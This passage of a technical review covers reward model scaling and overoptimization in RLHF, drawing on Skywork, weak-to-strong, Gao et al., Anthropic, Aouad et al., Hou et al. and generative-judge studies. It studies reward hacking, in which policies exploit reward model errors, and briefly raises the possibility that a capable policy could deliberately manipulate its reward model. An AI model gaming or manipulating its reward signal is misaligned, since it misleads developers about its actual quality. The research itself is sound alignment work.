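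Skywork attributes the result to its data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million public comparisons from more than 40 sources and kept 26 million. In the first stage, human annotators checked a small set of labels, using a search engine for factual claims and running code to test it. Language models then labeled more pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples in the prompt. The team trained a reward model on these labels, tested it on the human-checked set, and looked for new pairs similar to those it had misjudged. Eight rounds of this produced about a million comparisons.

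The second stage was automated. A pair stayed in the dataset if the reward model from the first stage agreed with its existing label. Otherwise, the team used language models to judge the pair. The team also used another reward model, trained only on labels that people had checked, to filter pairs.

The table compares the resulting reward models with INF-ORM, the strongest earlier open model in the comparison. The average covers seven benchmarks, including RewardBench 2.

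| Reward model | Parameters | Average of seven benchmarks | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, from Qwen3 | 0.6B | 70.9 | 61.3 |
| Skywork-V2, from Qwen3 | 1.7B | 75.2 | 68.3 |
| Skywork-V2, from Qwen3 | 4B | 77.8 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-V2, from Qwen3 | 8B | 79.3 | 78.2 |
| Skywork-V2, from Llama 3.2 | 1B | 72.3 | 64.3 |
| Skywork-V2, from Llama 3.2 | 3B | 77.1 | 74.7 |
| Skywork-V2, from Llama 3.1 | 8B | 85.8 | 84.1 |
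| INF-ORM, from Llama 3.1 | 70B | 73.8 | 76.5 |

The 1.7B model has a higher average score than a reward model 41 times its size, although it scores eight points lower on RewardBench 2. For an experimental 8B version, Skywork added the pairs that the filtering had rejected to the training data, with their labels reversed. This version averaged 88.6 and scored 86.5 on RewardBench 2.

Several experiments suggest that better labels, rather than more pairs, improved accuracy. Adding 12 million unfiltered comparisons did not improve on the initial reward model, but about 290,000 filtered ones were enough for an 8B model to beat the earlier 70B model. How humans labeled the pairs also made a large difference. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average score from 71.0 to 71.4, which is within the variation between data samples. Notes on what a good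 answer should contain raised it to 72.1, and the full procedure with search engines and other tools raised it to 74.2.

Skywork's 8B model correctly predicted 77.3% of the Chatbot Arena votes in the benchmark that Wang and colleagues used, while their own fine-tuned 72B models stayed below 70%. Unless some of the test pairs were in Skywork's public training data, disagreement among voters can't explain why WorldPM's curves were flat on this benchmark, since the right training data let a much smaller model predict more of the votes.

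Model size still mattered with good data. All the Skywork models trained on the same 26 million pairs, and in both families the larger ones scored higher. The 8B Qwen3 model scored 8.4 points higher than the 0.6B one. Liu and colleagues did not train a 70B model on the filtered data because of the cost, and they acknowledge that larger starting models bring greater gains. Their comparison shows that a small reward model with good data can beat a large one with worse data, but not how much better a large one with good data would do.

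Small scalar reward models remain weakest at difficult reasoning. On JudgeBench, which uses hard questions with verifiable answers, the 8B Skywork model averaged 80.0, while OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model released in early 2025, averaged 86.2 at its highest setting. o3-mini judged every coding pair correctly, compared with 78.6% for the Skywork model, but the Skywork model did better on knowledge questions, with 76.6% to o3-mini's 67.5%. Writing out the reasoning seems to help a judge find a bug or a faulty step, but it can't supply facts the judge never learned.

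### When the labels come from a weaker judge

Careful labeling works only while the labelers can tell which answer is better. On proofs, programs or research reports that labelers can't fully check, a large reward model may be more capable than the people or models that label its training data. Does it then learn to judge as well as it could, or only as well as its labelers?

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this situation in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small language model in place of the human labeler. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to estimate what the student could have achieved.

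The measure they introduced, performance gap recovered, is

(student − weak model) / (large model with correct labels − weak model).

Suppose the weak model is 60% accurate, the student 65%, and the large model trained on correct labels 80%. The student has recovered 5 points of the 20-point gap, or 25%. A value of 0% means the student does no better than the weak model, and 100% means it matches the large model trained on correct labels.

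The OpenAI team used models from the GPT-4 family and found that large students often recovered more than half the gap on standard language tasks, such as answering questions about a passage. On chess puzzles, the share recovered depended heavily on how far apart the two models were, and could exceed 40% when they were close. Recovery was worst in reward modeling, where students trained to predict the human preferences collected for ChatGPT usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Training the large model to imitate the text of the answers before giving it the weak labels helped, but did not close the gap.

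That result gave little reason to hope that a larger reward model would correct its labelers' mistakes. Later results with openly available models are much better, at least on test pairs from the dataset used in training. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B Llama model on comparisons labeled by a 1B one, and an 8B Qwen3 model on comparisons labeled by a 1.7B one. They did this on six datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. With the basic method, the larger model became more accurate than its labeler on test pairs from the training dataset in nine of the 12 cases.

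The share of the accuracy gap that the student recovered varied widely. On HelpSteer3, the Llama teacher was 74.0% accurate, the student 75.7%, and the 8B model trained on correct labels 79.3%, so the student recovered 32% of the gap between the other two. On Anthropic's helpfulness data it recovered 99%. For Qwen on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the student recovered about 1,000%, because the weak and strong models differed by only 0.08 points and the student gained 0.8. When the gap is that small, the ratio mostly reflects chance, and differences in accuracy are a better guide.

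The small gaps also make it hard to compare this study with OpenAI's. An 8B model that is only a few points better than its 1B teacher can't get much worse by training on the teacher's labels. The gaps between OpenAI's models were much larger, which is closer to what worries people who expect policies to become more capable than their human judges.

The more useful finding of the 2026 study comes from its second test, in which Le and colleagues evaluated each student, without further training, on comparisons from a different dataset on the same broad subject. The table shows the results for the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3. The last row shows a reference model trained on correct labels from the dataset used for each test.

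| Model | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness data |
|---|---|---|
| 1B teacher, correct HelpSteer3 labels | 74.0% | 53.0% |
| 8B student, teacher's labels | 75.7% | 54.4% |
| 8B model, correct HelpSteer3 labels | 79.3% | 61.0% |
| 8B model, correct labels from the test's own dataset | 79.3% | 72.6% |

On Anthropic's data, the student is 18.2 points behind the last model. A reward model trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels is 11.7 points behind, so changing datasets accounts for that much of the loss, and the weak labels account for the remaining 6.6 points. Across all the pairs of datasets, the student lost an average of 6.4 points, 5.2 from the change of dataset and only 1.2 from the weak labels.

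Le and colleagues suspected that training on a narrow set of weak labels was overwriting the large model's general knowledge, so they added a penalty that keeps its internal states near those of the original pretrained model. This reduced the average loss on new datasets to 5.5 points, of which weak labels accounted for 0.2. In the example from the table, accuracy on Anthropic's data rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, about as high as with correct HelpSteer3 labels. The penalty didn't always help. A Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8% on Anthropic's data, worse than its teacher.

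For reward models of this size, mistakes by a moderately weaker labeler reduce accuracy less than a change of dataset does. But preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's data, and the labelers followed different instructions. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore reflect different ideas of a good answer, which no reward model could anticipate. A small model's mistakes also differ from a person's. The OpenAI team warned that a strong model might imitate human errors more easily because it has trained on so much human writing. In that case, models trained on human labels could do worse than these experiments suggest.

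### Fixed pairs and a policy in training

RLHF also changes the answers that the reward model scores, by training the policy to produce answers with high scores. The wrong answers in a benchmark come from other language models or from researchers who planted the defects, not from a policy trained for thousands of updates to raise the score of the reward model under test.

This matters little with light optimization, such as best-of-N with a small N. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers from an 8B policy, and the quality of the chosen answers correlated strongly (0.87) with the models' scores on RewardBench 2. Benchmark scores predicted PPO results much less well. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between RLHF results and scores on the original RewardBench among the leading reward models of the time.

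Accuracy on random pairs is also a poor guide to rare mistakes. A reward model might judge almost everything correctly but give its highest score to one kind of bad answer, which the starting policy writes once in a thousand attempts. Only 0.2% of random pairs would contain such an answer, so the flaw would lower pairwise accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, too little for most benchmarks to detect. But best-of-16 sampling would pick such an answer 1.6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 would pick one 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning can do even more damage, because it can make such answers the policy's usual reply.

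## Experiments that replace human judgement with a larger reward model

The harm from a reward model's rare mistakes can be seen only by optimizing against the model and repeatedly checking whether the answers actually improve. Gao and colleagues could check often, for reward models of many sizes, because they used a large reward model, called the gold model, in place of human labelers.

### How the simulated judge works

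The team used InstructGPT's fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, trained on the labelers' demonstrations, as policies and its 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model.

A policy wrote pairs of answers, the gold model scored them, and the team marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They produced 100,000 comparisons this way, set aside 10,000 for testing, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the other 90,000. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-N in some experiments and PPO in others, and tracked the gold scores of the resulting answers.

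The labels were much less noisy than human ones, because the gold model gives the same pair the same label every time. The team shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100 answers, the proxy scored a sentence about tornadoes and sharp debris highest, at 0.90, but its gold score was −0.34. Results for a single prompt vary erratically as the number of answers grows, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

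### The two fitted laws

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL distance, following earlier work at Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found that reward rises roughly linearly with this square root for much of training. The paper suggests that this is because, for a small change in the policy, the gain in reward is proportional to the size of the change, while the KL distance is proportional to the square of that size.

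The straight line holds only for the reward that the policy is trained to raise, and only for a while. For the gold reward, Gao and colleagues fitted two formulas:

best-of-N: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

R is the average gain in gold reward over the starting policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the method and the reward model. In best-of-N, a is the curve's initial slope, and b determines how quickly the gains shrink and turn into losses. If b were zero, gold reward would keep rising in a straight line.

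The team chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, a KL distance of about 6 nats, and then used it to predict results accurately up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for the first small steps of training. The team tried several alternatives, but these either extrapolated worse or needed another constant, and it found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

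### Where gold reward peaks

The formulas give the point at which a developer should stop. For best-of-N, the slope of the curve is a − 2bd. Setting this to zero puts the peak at

d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b).

(A figure caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b, so the peak is at

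d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gain is b × exp(a/b − 1).

In an invented best-of-N case where a is 1 and b is 0.25, the gain peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, a KL distance of 4 nats. The KL distance for best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is close to log N − 1 when N is large, so at the peak log N is about 5 and N is about 148. The table shows the rest of the curve.

| d | KL distance (nats) | Approximate N | Gain in gold reward |
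|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 148 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

In this case, choosing from 22,000 answers is no better than choosing from six. The proxy reward would still be rising in the last row, because the highest score can only go up as answers are added. Few developers would sample that many answers, so best-of-N is fairly safe with constants like these. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further from its starting point, since each update builds on the last.

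### What a larger reward model changes

As the proxy grew, b fell smoothly for both methods, roughly in line with the logarithm of the parameter count. In best-of-N, a also changed smoothly with size. In reinforcement learning, a could be held constant for every proxy from 3 million to 3 billion parameters without worsening the fit, so the whole benefit of a larger reward model came from a lower b.

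Suppose that a is 1 and a small reward model has a b of 0.5. Gold reward then peaks at a KL distance of 7.4 nats, with a gain of 1.36. If a larger reward model lowers b to 0.4, the peak moves to 20 nats and the gain rises to 1.79. Cutting b by a fifth therefore almost triples the KL distance at the peak and raises the maximum gain by about a third. The two curves are hard to tell apart early in training, with identical gains at 1 nat and gains of 1.31 and 1.45 at 4 nats.

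This fits the earlier guess that InstructGPT's policies had changed too little for the advantage of a larger reward model to appear. It is still a guess, because Gao and colleagues tested no proxy reward model above 3 billion parameters.

The team offers an explanation of the constants based on Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Suppose first that the proxy score equals the gold score plus random error. Selecting the highest-scoring answers then partly selects for errors that happen to raise the score. If gold scores and errors follow bell curves of equal width, the gold score rises half as much as the proxy score. This kind of error therefore slows the improvement but never reverses it.

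A reversal requires systematic mistakes on unfamiliar answers. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, a proxy might learn that length is always good and keep rewarding it after it stops helping. Gao and colleagues suggest that random error mostly affects *a* and that distribution shift is mostly responsible for *b*. On this reading, their larger reward models were better because they more accurately scored answers unlike those in their training data. The explanation fits the shape of the curves, but they did not measure the two kinds of error separately.

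*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports a similar effect of size in much smaller models. Reward models with 160 million parameters consistently led to higher gold scores than those with 70 million, and the difference was largest when the researchers combined the scores of several reward models.

### The effect of more comparisons

Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of training data, mostly with a 12-million-parameter proxy. More comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but a and b didn't follow a neat trend with the amount of data, as they had with proxy size.

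Proxies of every size were barely better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Three more passes through the same data lowered the loss only to 0.684 and left the gold score unchanged, whereas a single pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655 and produced much better answers. Above about 2,000 comparisons, larger proxies generally improved faster as the data grew.

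Surprisingly, larger proxy reward models did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to reach the threshold. In the 2022 version of the paper, Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result contradicted some of their other internal findings and might be an artifact of the setup. In the 2023 conference version, they mentioned only the possible artifact. The warning doesn't apply to their results on reward model size or policy size.

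The team had also expected that two reward models with the same loss on test comparisons would hold up equally well under optimization, whether they reached that loss with a larger network or with more data. They found only weak evidence for this. If it is true, a developer could make up for a small reward model by collecting more comparisons, at least until the small network stopped improving.

### A larger policy against the same reward model

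Gao and colleagues tested whether a larger policy finds a reward model's flaws sooner by optimizing policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. But gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. The larger policy also moved a shorter KL distance in the same number of training steps. They saw similar results with a 3-billion-parameter proxy.

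These results support keeping a small reward model while the policy grows. The larger policy did not exploit the proxy more than the smaller policy did, whether the proxy was half the larger policy's size (3B) or 500 times smaller (12M). Gao and colleagues suggest that RLHF may work like updating a prior belief, with the starting policy as the prior. A larger policy would then model the human demonstrations better but be no better at finding mistakes in the reward model.

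The experiment compared only two policy sizes, a factor of five apart, and the team describes it as a brief exploration. NVIDIA later reported the opposite pattern in much larger policies, which increasingly exploited weaknesses in its reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, when the reward model reasoned before giving its verdict, an 8B policy also peaked much earlier in training than smaller policies did. However, these experiments measure different things, since a policy could peak after fewer training steps because it changes faster, and still peak at the same KL distance.

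Gao and colleagues advise caution in extrapolating the smooth trends in their experiment, because a sufficiently capable policy might deliberately manipulate its reward model. They considered their own policies too weak to do this, but the trends may break down if larger policies can.

### Penalties and fresh reward models

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When the team added one, the gold reward at any given KL distance stayed the same. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle earlier on the same curve, as stopping training early would. The proxy reward at a given KL distance was higher with a penalty, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. The team had some evidence that this finding depends on the training settings. If it holds generally, a penalty can keep a policy from going past the peak in gold reward, but raising that peak takes a better reward model.

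KL distances also can't be compared directly across methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL distance than best-of-N to reach the same proxy reward. Some of the change in a policy is unrelated to the reward and increases the distance without affecting quality. A developer therefore can't find the best stopping point for one method and use it for the other.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate what a team would gain by replacing the reward model during training. If the policy travels a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, every stage gains (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)). Adding the stages together gives

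R = d(a − b log d + b log k).

Using k reward models in succession instead of one adds b × d × log k to the gain. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 2.72, one reward model gives a gain of 1.36, and four would give about 3.2. The calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good on the current policy's answers as the first was on the original ones, and that the distances from each stage can be added together. The team tested neither assumption and expected the formula to fail when the stages became very short.

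Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, 2024) reports similar declines at large KL distances in methods without one.

### Anthropic's training and test reward models

Bai and colleagues looked for overoptimization without a gold model. They split Anthropic's human comparisons in half and trained separate reward models on each half. They then used PPO to train policies against the reward models from the first half (the training reward models) and scored the answers with those from the second (the test reward models). Because the policies never trained against the test reward models, they couldn't learn those models' individual mistakes. If the training score keeps rising but the test score rises less or falls, the policy is probably exploiting quirks of the model it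 trained against.

The reward models and the policies each came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The team trained every policy against a 52B reward model in one set of runs and against a reward model of the policy's own size in the other. They scored every policy with test reward models of all seven sizes.

The training and test reward models gave similar scores up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the training reward model gave the higher average score. Small policies trained against equally small reward models eventually did poorly according to a 52B reward model. Policies of the same sizes trained against a 52B reward model did better, so small policy size alone can't explain the poor results.

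Small test reward models were also worse at telling policies apart. After 200,000 training samples, larger policies scored higher than smaller ones, and the gap was wider with larger test reward models. A small reward model can score a much larger policy, but its scores reflect less of the improvement. This also matters in training, because a reward model that gives similar scores to good and very good answers does little to train a policy to write the very good ones.

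Several features of the test limit what it can detect. The policies wrote at most 32 tokens per answer, far less than a modern assistant. Almost all the comparisons involved answers from 52B models, so the small policies' answers differed from the text the reward models were trained on, and some of the small-policy runs became unstable. The two halves of the data came from the same crowdworkers, and the reward models had the same pretraining. If the training and test reward models make the same mistake, both scores rise and the test does not detect it.

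Bai and colleagues found a mistake that Anthropic's reward models shared. A researcher wrote a fluent answer about American presidential elections that gave the total number of electors as 270, which is the number needed to win. The reward models strongly preferred it to an honest answer that admitted not knowing. They had trained only on text from language models, so human-written answers may have been unusually hard for them. But if a policy learned to write answers like this one, splitting the data would not reveal the problem.

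In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the reward model that replaces human judgement is larger than every proxy and correct by definition, so the experiment counts every mistake a proxy makes, including those caused by its small size. Anthropic's test mostly detects mistakes that depend on which half of the data a reward model was trained on. When the training and test reward models are the same size, the gap between their scores will often understate how much the policy is exploiting the training model.

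Anthropic also had crowdworkers compare versions of some of its later policies saved at different points in training. They saw much less improvement than the reward model's scores predicted. Exploitation of the reward model caused part of this gap, but a large share arose because the training prompts differed from the conversations crowdworkers had with the models.

### A revised law for the amount of data

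None of this work produced a formula for how much a developer gains from more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. The best achievable gain in gold reward grows as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the largest KL distance the developer allows. Whichever of log M and K is smaller limits the gain.

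The formula comes from a simplified model. Every possible answer has a gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of all answers eligible. A policy that knows nothing about the rewards gets the average reward. A policy that stays within K nats of KL divergence from that starting point can raise its expected reward by at most σ√(2K), however much it knows about the rewards.

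The data impose a separate limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are eligible for a given prompt, and provide no information about any other answer. At best, a policy can find the highest reward among the answers the data cover. The highest of m draws from a bell curve is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean, so the gain grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues prove a limit of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), which allows for prompts with no eligible answers in the data. They also show that a well-chosen set of comparisons can come within a constant factor of the combined limit, even with noisy labels.

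This suggests that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a developer who collects ten times as many can let the policy move about 2.3 nats further. A budget larger than the data support brings no benefit and risks overoptimization.

To test the formula, the team used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA as the gold model. A 4B Qwen3 model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which made 300 comparisons per prompt and 300,000 in all. The team trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They had each proxy choose among N answers to each of 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any N.

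The square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. For the 0.6B proxy it explained 99.2%, compared with 80% for the square root of M and 57% for M. With simulated disagreement, which reversed about a third of the labels, it explained 95% to 96%. Results were similar when the team replaced best-of-N with a reweighting of the sampled answers that approximates the ideal policy under a KL penalty.

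These figures are stronger evidence against steady growth in M than for the square root. Each fit used ten reward models and two adjustable constants. For the 0.6B proxy, log M without the square root did almost as well, at 99.0%. Statistical tests favored the square root for the two larger proxies with clean labels, but not for the smallest one.

The largest dataset has 500 times as many comparisons as the smallest. If data are the limit and the constants are ignored, the formula predicts that the gain will rise by a factor of

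√(log 300,000 / log 600) = √(12.6 / 6.4) ≈ 1.4.

Another 500-fold increase, to 150 million comparisons, would multiply the gain by only 1.2. Different constants could change these figures considerably. If only one answer in a hundred is eligible for a given prompt and log M becomes log(pM), the first increase roughly doubles the gain. Either way, collecting more comparisons of the same kind soon yields little improvement for the money. This agrees with Skywork's finding that 12 million unfiltered comparisons did not improve on its initial reward model.

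The theory assumes that developers choose the pairs before they know anything about the rewards. A team that collects comparisons of its current policy's best answers may do better, but the formula does not predict how much better. The formula also has no term for the size of the reward model. The proof allows the policy to make the best possible use of the data, which a small network may be unable to do.

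The formula also doesn't describe what happens after the peak. It levels off when K exceeds log M, while the curves Gao and colleagues measured turn downward. The two results are compatible because Aouad and colleagues calculate what is achievable with an ideal proxy, whose score for each answer is the best estimate the data allow. Optimizing harder against such a proxy never lowers the expected gold reward. Real reward models can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar answers, so optimizing too hard against them can lower it.

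Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed 4B model rather than training a policy, so the KL distance in their best-of-N tests never exceeded 8 nats. Reinforcement learning can reach much larger KL distances and produce answers the original model would almost never write.

### When the judge is also a reward model

These experiments treat the gold model's scores as correct, but the gold model is still a network trained on human choices. The one Gao and colleagues used agreed with its own labelers on only 72.4% of comparisons. For the riddle about holes and water, it scored an answer about potholes damaging passing vehicles higher (0.55) than "A sponge" (0.48). The proxy had selected the pothole answer from 30,000 candidates.

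This kind of experiment cannot detect flaws that a proxy copies from its gold model. Gao and colleagues mention that in other InstructGPT experiments, optimized policies wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. If a gold model also overrates length, gold reward will keep rising as answers get longer, and human readers would notice the overoptimization well before it appeared in the curves. Gao and colleagues' proxies and gold model were all GPT-3 networks, and this similarity adds to the problem. Aouad and colleagues reduced the similarity by using a gold model built on Llama and proxies built on Qwen3.

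In both experiments with a gold model, the gold model was at least as large as the policy. Gao and colleagues' largest policy had 6 billion parameters, the same as their gold model, and Aouad and colleagues used a 70B gold model to judge a 4B policy. Anthropic used small reward models to score much larger policies, but its largest reward model was as big as its largest policy. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about policies more capable than the best available judge.

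## Training runs that vary the size of the reward model and of the policy

Mathematics and programming problems come with answer keys, so researchers can use them to measure a policy's progress even when no available judge is more capable than the policy. In late 2024, Hou and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI relied mainly on such problems to evaluate policies with 9 to 200 billion parameters. They also varied the size of the reward model, so their runs show how the gain from training changes when either model is made larger and the other stays the same size.

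### A larger reward model for a 9B policy

Most of the runs started from a supervised version of GLM4-9B, an open language model from Zhipu. About 40% of the training data came from general conversation and the rest from mathematics and programming. GLM4-9B and larger models in the same family generated the answers that the reward models learned to score.

The team trained a 9B and a 32B reward model on the same data. The table shows the policy's average score on five tests after training against each reward model. The tests cover competition mathematics, school mathematics, graduate-level science, programming and general knowledge. Before RLHF, the policy averaged 50.7.

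| Algorithm | Answers per prompt | 9B reward model | 32B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4 | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| GRPO | 4 | 52.0 | 53.6 |
| PPO | 16 | 53.0 | 53.6 |
| GRPO | 16 | 53.1 | 53.9 |

The larger reward model did better in all four comparisons, but its lead was about half as large when the policy wrote 16 answers per prompt. A developer could therefore make up much of the difference by sampling more answers. Scoring 16 answers with a 9B model takes roughly as much computation as scoring four with a 32B model, but the policy also has to write and train on four times as many answers. Hou and colleagues describe the larger reward model as a cost-effective choice.

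The benefit of a larger reward model depended on the task. On MATH, a set of competition problems, PPO with four answers per prompt raised the score from 48.2 to 51.4 with the 9B reward model and to 53.5 with the 32B one. General knowledge scores fell slightly with both, a little more with the 32B model. On AlignBench, a Chinese-language test of open-ended answers, training with the smaller reward model gave clearly better results. The team suggests that the larger one overfitted noise in the preference labels. WorldPM reports a similar split, in fixed comparisons, between questions with correct answers and people's preferences.

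### Why larger policies gained less

Hou and colleagues kept the reward model at 32B and trained policies of increasing size with the same procedure. The average gain on MATH, programming and graduate-level science fell from 4.4% for the 9B policy to 1.9% for the 200B policy. These figures are most likely percentage points, since the 9B policy's gains on those tests average 4.5 points with PPO and four answers per prompt.

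The team tentatively attributes the smaller gains to inaccurate reward models, which would add noise to training. This would fit the idea that a policy can outgrow its reward model. But gains would also shrink if the reward model were equally useful to both policies and the larger one had less left to learn. Gao and colleagues saw larger policies start with higher scores and gain less, but did not find that they exploited the reward model more.

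The size of this headroom effect depends on where the 200B policy started. The 9B policy averaged 32.3% on the three tests before RLHF, so it got 67.7% of the questions wrong, and its gain of 4.4 points removed about 6.5% of those errors. If the 200B policy started at 71%, removing 6.5% of its errors would add 1.9 points, which is the gain Hou and colleagues measured. If it started at 50%, the same reduction would add 3.3 points, and headroom would explain only part of the decline. Even this calculation may overestimate the gain to expect from the larger policy, because the problems it still gets wrong are probably the hardest.

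Gains also shrank as the policy grew when the team used a 200B reward model, which was never smaller than the policy. Reward models being smaller than their policies therefore can't fully explain the shrinking gains. Relative size could still contribute, since the 200B reward model was 22 times the size of the smallest policy but the same size as the largest.

Hou and colleagues also compared PPO with best-of-N, using the same reward models, and PPO improved scores much less. The reward models could already be used to select better answers than the trained policy usually wrote, so part of the shortfall arose in training the policy on their scores. The team used one training procedure at every size, and settings that suit a 9B policy may not be the best for a 200B one.

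Training against an answer key could separate these explanations. A team could train each policy twice on the same problems with the same settings, once with rewards from the reward model and once with rewards from the key. The key's only judging errors on these problems would be accepting correct answers reached by bad reasoning. If the 200B policy gained 1.9 points with the reward model and 2.2 with the key, the reward model would be reducing the gain very little, and limited headroom or the algorithm would explain why the gain was small. If it gained 6 points with the key instead, the reward model would be the main obstacle. The same pair of runs with the 9B policy would show whether the reduction from using a reward model grows with policy size.

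Hou and colleagues did not run this comparison. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards has since greatly improved reasoning. This improvement suggests that the policies of 2024 could have learned more than they did in these runs. It is unclear how much of the difference is due to the reward, because newer policies also write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and developers train them for longer.

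### Story writing with judges of five sizes

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, published in October 2026, Angel Raychev, Nathan Lile and Rafael Rafailov trained Qwen3 policies with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters against Qwen3 generative reward models, or judges, with between 0.6 and 14 billion. They chose creative writing as the task because no program can check whether a short story is good, so the policy depends entirely on its reward model.

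The gold judge was a 32B model that Raychev and colleagues trained on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit. Both stories in a pair were written for the same prompt, and the one with more votes counted as better. On 1,000 other pairs, the gold judge picked the story with more votes 79% of the time. The team then used it to label about 21,800 further pairs and trained the smaller judges on those labels.

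The team trained two versions of each small judge. The answer-only version learned to imitate the gold judge's verdicts. The reasoning version learned through GRPO, with a reward whenever its final verdict matched the gold judge's.

The team trained the policies with online DPO. At each step, the current policy wrote two stories for a prompt, and the judge compared them in both orders. If the two verdicts canceled out, the team discarded the pair. Otherwise, the DPO loss made the preferred story more likely and the other less likely. DPO often uses a fixed set of labeled pairs, but here the judge serves as a reward model and labels new pairs throughout training, so the policy can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

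Every 10 steps, the policy wrote stories for a fixed set of test prompts, and the gold judge compared them with stories from other policies and other stages of training. The team converted the wins and losses into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If one policy's rating is D points higher than another's, the gold judge should prefer its story with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

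A lead of 100 points therefore means winning 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 400 means winning 91%. The formula is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale. Only differences between ratings from the same set of comparisons are meaningful, so a policy's rating from the gold judge can't be compared with its rating from a small judge.

### Judges larger than the policy

A 4B policy kept improving as its answer-only judge grew beyond the policy's own size. The average of each run's five best ratings was 1,467 with a 4B judge, 1,513 with an 8B judge and 1,630 with a 14B judge. By the rating formula, the gold judge would prefer stories from the policy trained with the 14B judge over those from the policy trained with the 4B judge about 72% of the time. Larger reasoning judges also helped up to a point, but the policy scored slightly higher with the 8B one (1,488) than with the 14B one (1,437).

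Raychev and colleagues fitted a line to the results. With answer-only judges, doubling the policy's size was associated with a rise of 176 Elo points, and doubling the judge's size with a rise of 136. With reasoning judges, the rises were 119 and 116. The fit explains 95% of the variation but uses six adjustable constants for only 16 results, and the team treats it as a description of these runs.

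These runs also can't show whether a larger policy needs a larger judge. The team varied the judge's size only with a 4B policy, and the policy's size only with a 4B judge. Measuring how the two sizes interact would require runs that change both, such as an 8B policy with a 14B judge. If the 8B policy gained more from the larger judge than the 4B policy did, the need for a capable judge would be growing with policy size.

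The results show that a judge can be smaller than its policy and still work well. An 8B policy trained with a 4B answer-only judge had the highest average Elo rating in the study, 1,645. This doesn't contradict the shrinking gains in Hou and colleagues' experiment, which subtracted the starting score. An Elo rating measures how well the finished policy writes, which includes the advantage a larger policy has before any RLHF.

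### Accurate judges that trained worse policies

At every size, the reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge on fixed pairs of stories more often than the answer-only judge did, so a developer choosing by pairwise accuracy would have picked the reasoning judge. But in seven of eight settings, training with the reasoning judge produced a policy with a lower peak rating than training with the answer-only judge.

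| Policy | Judge | Lead of answer-only judge in peak Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
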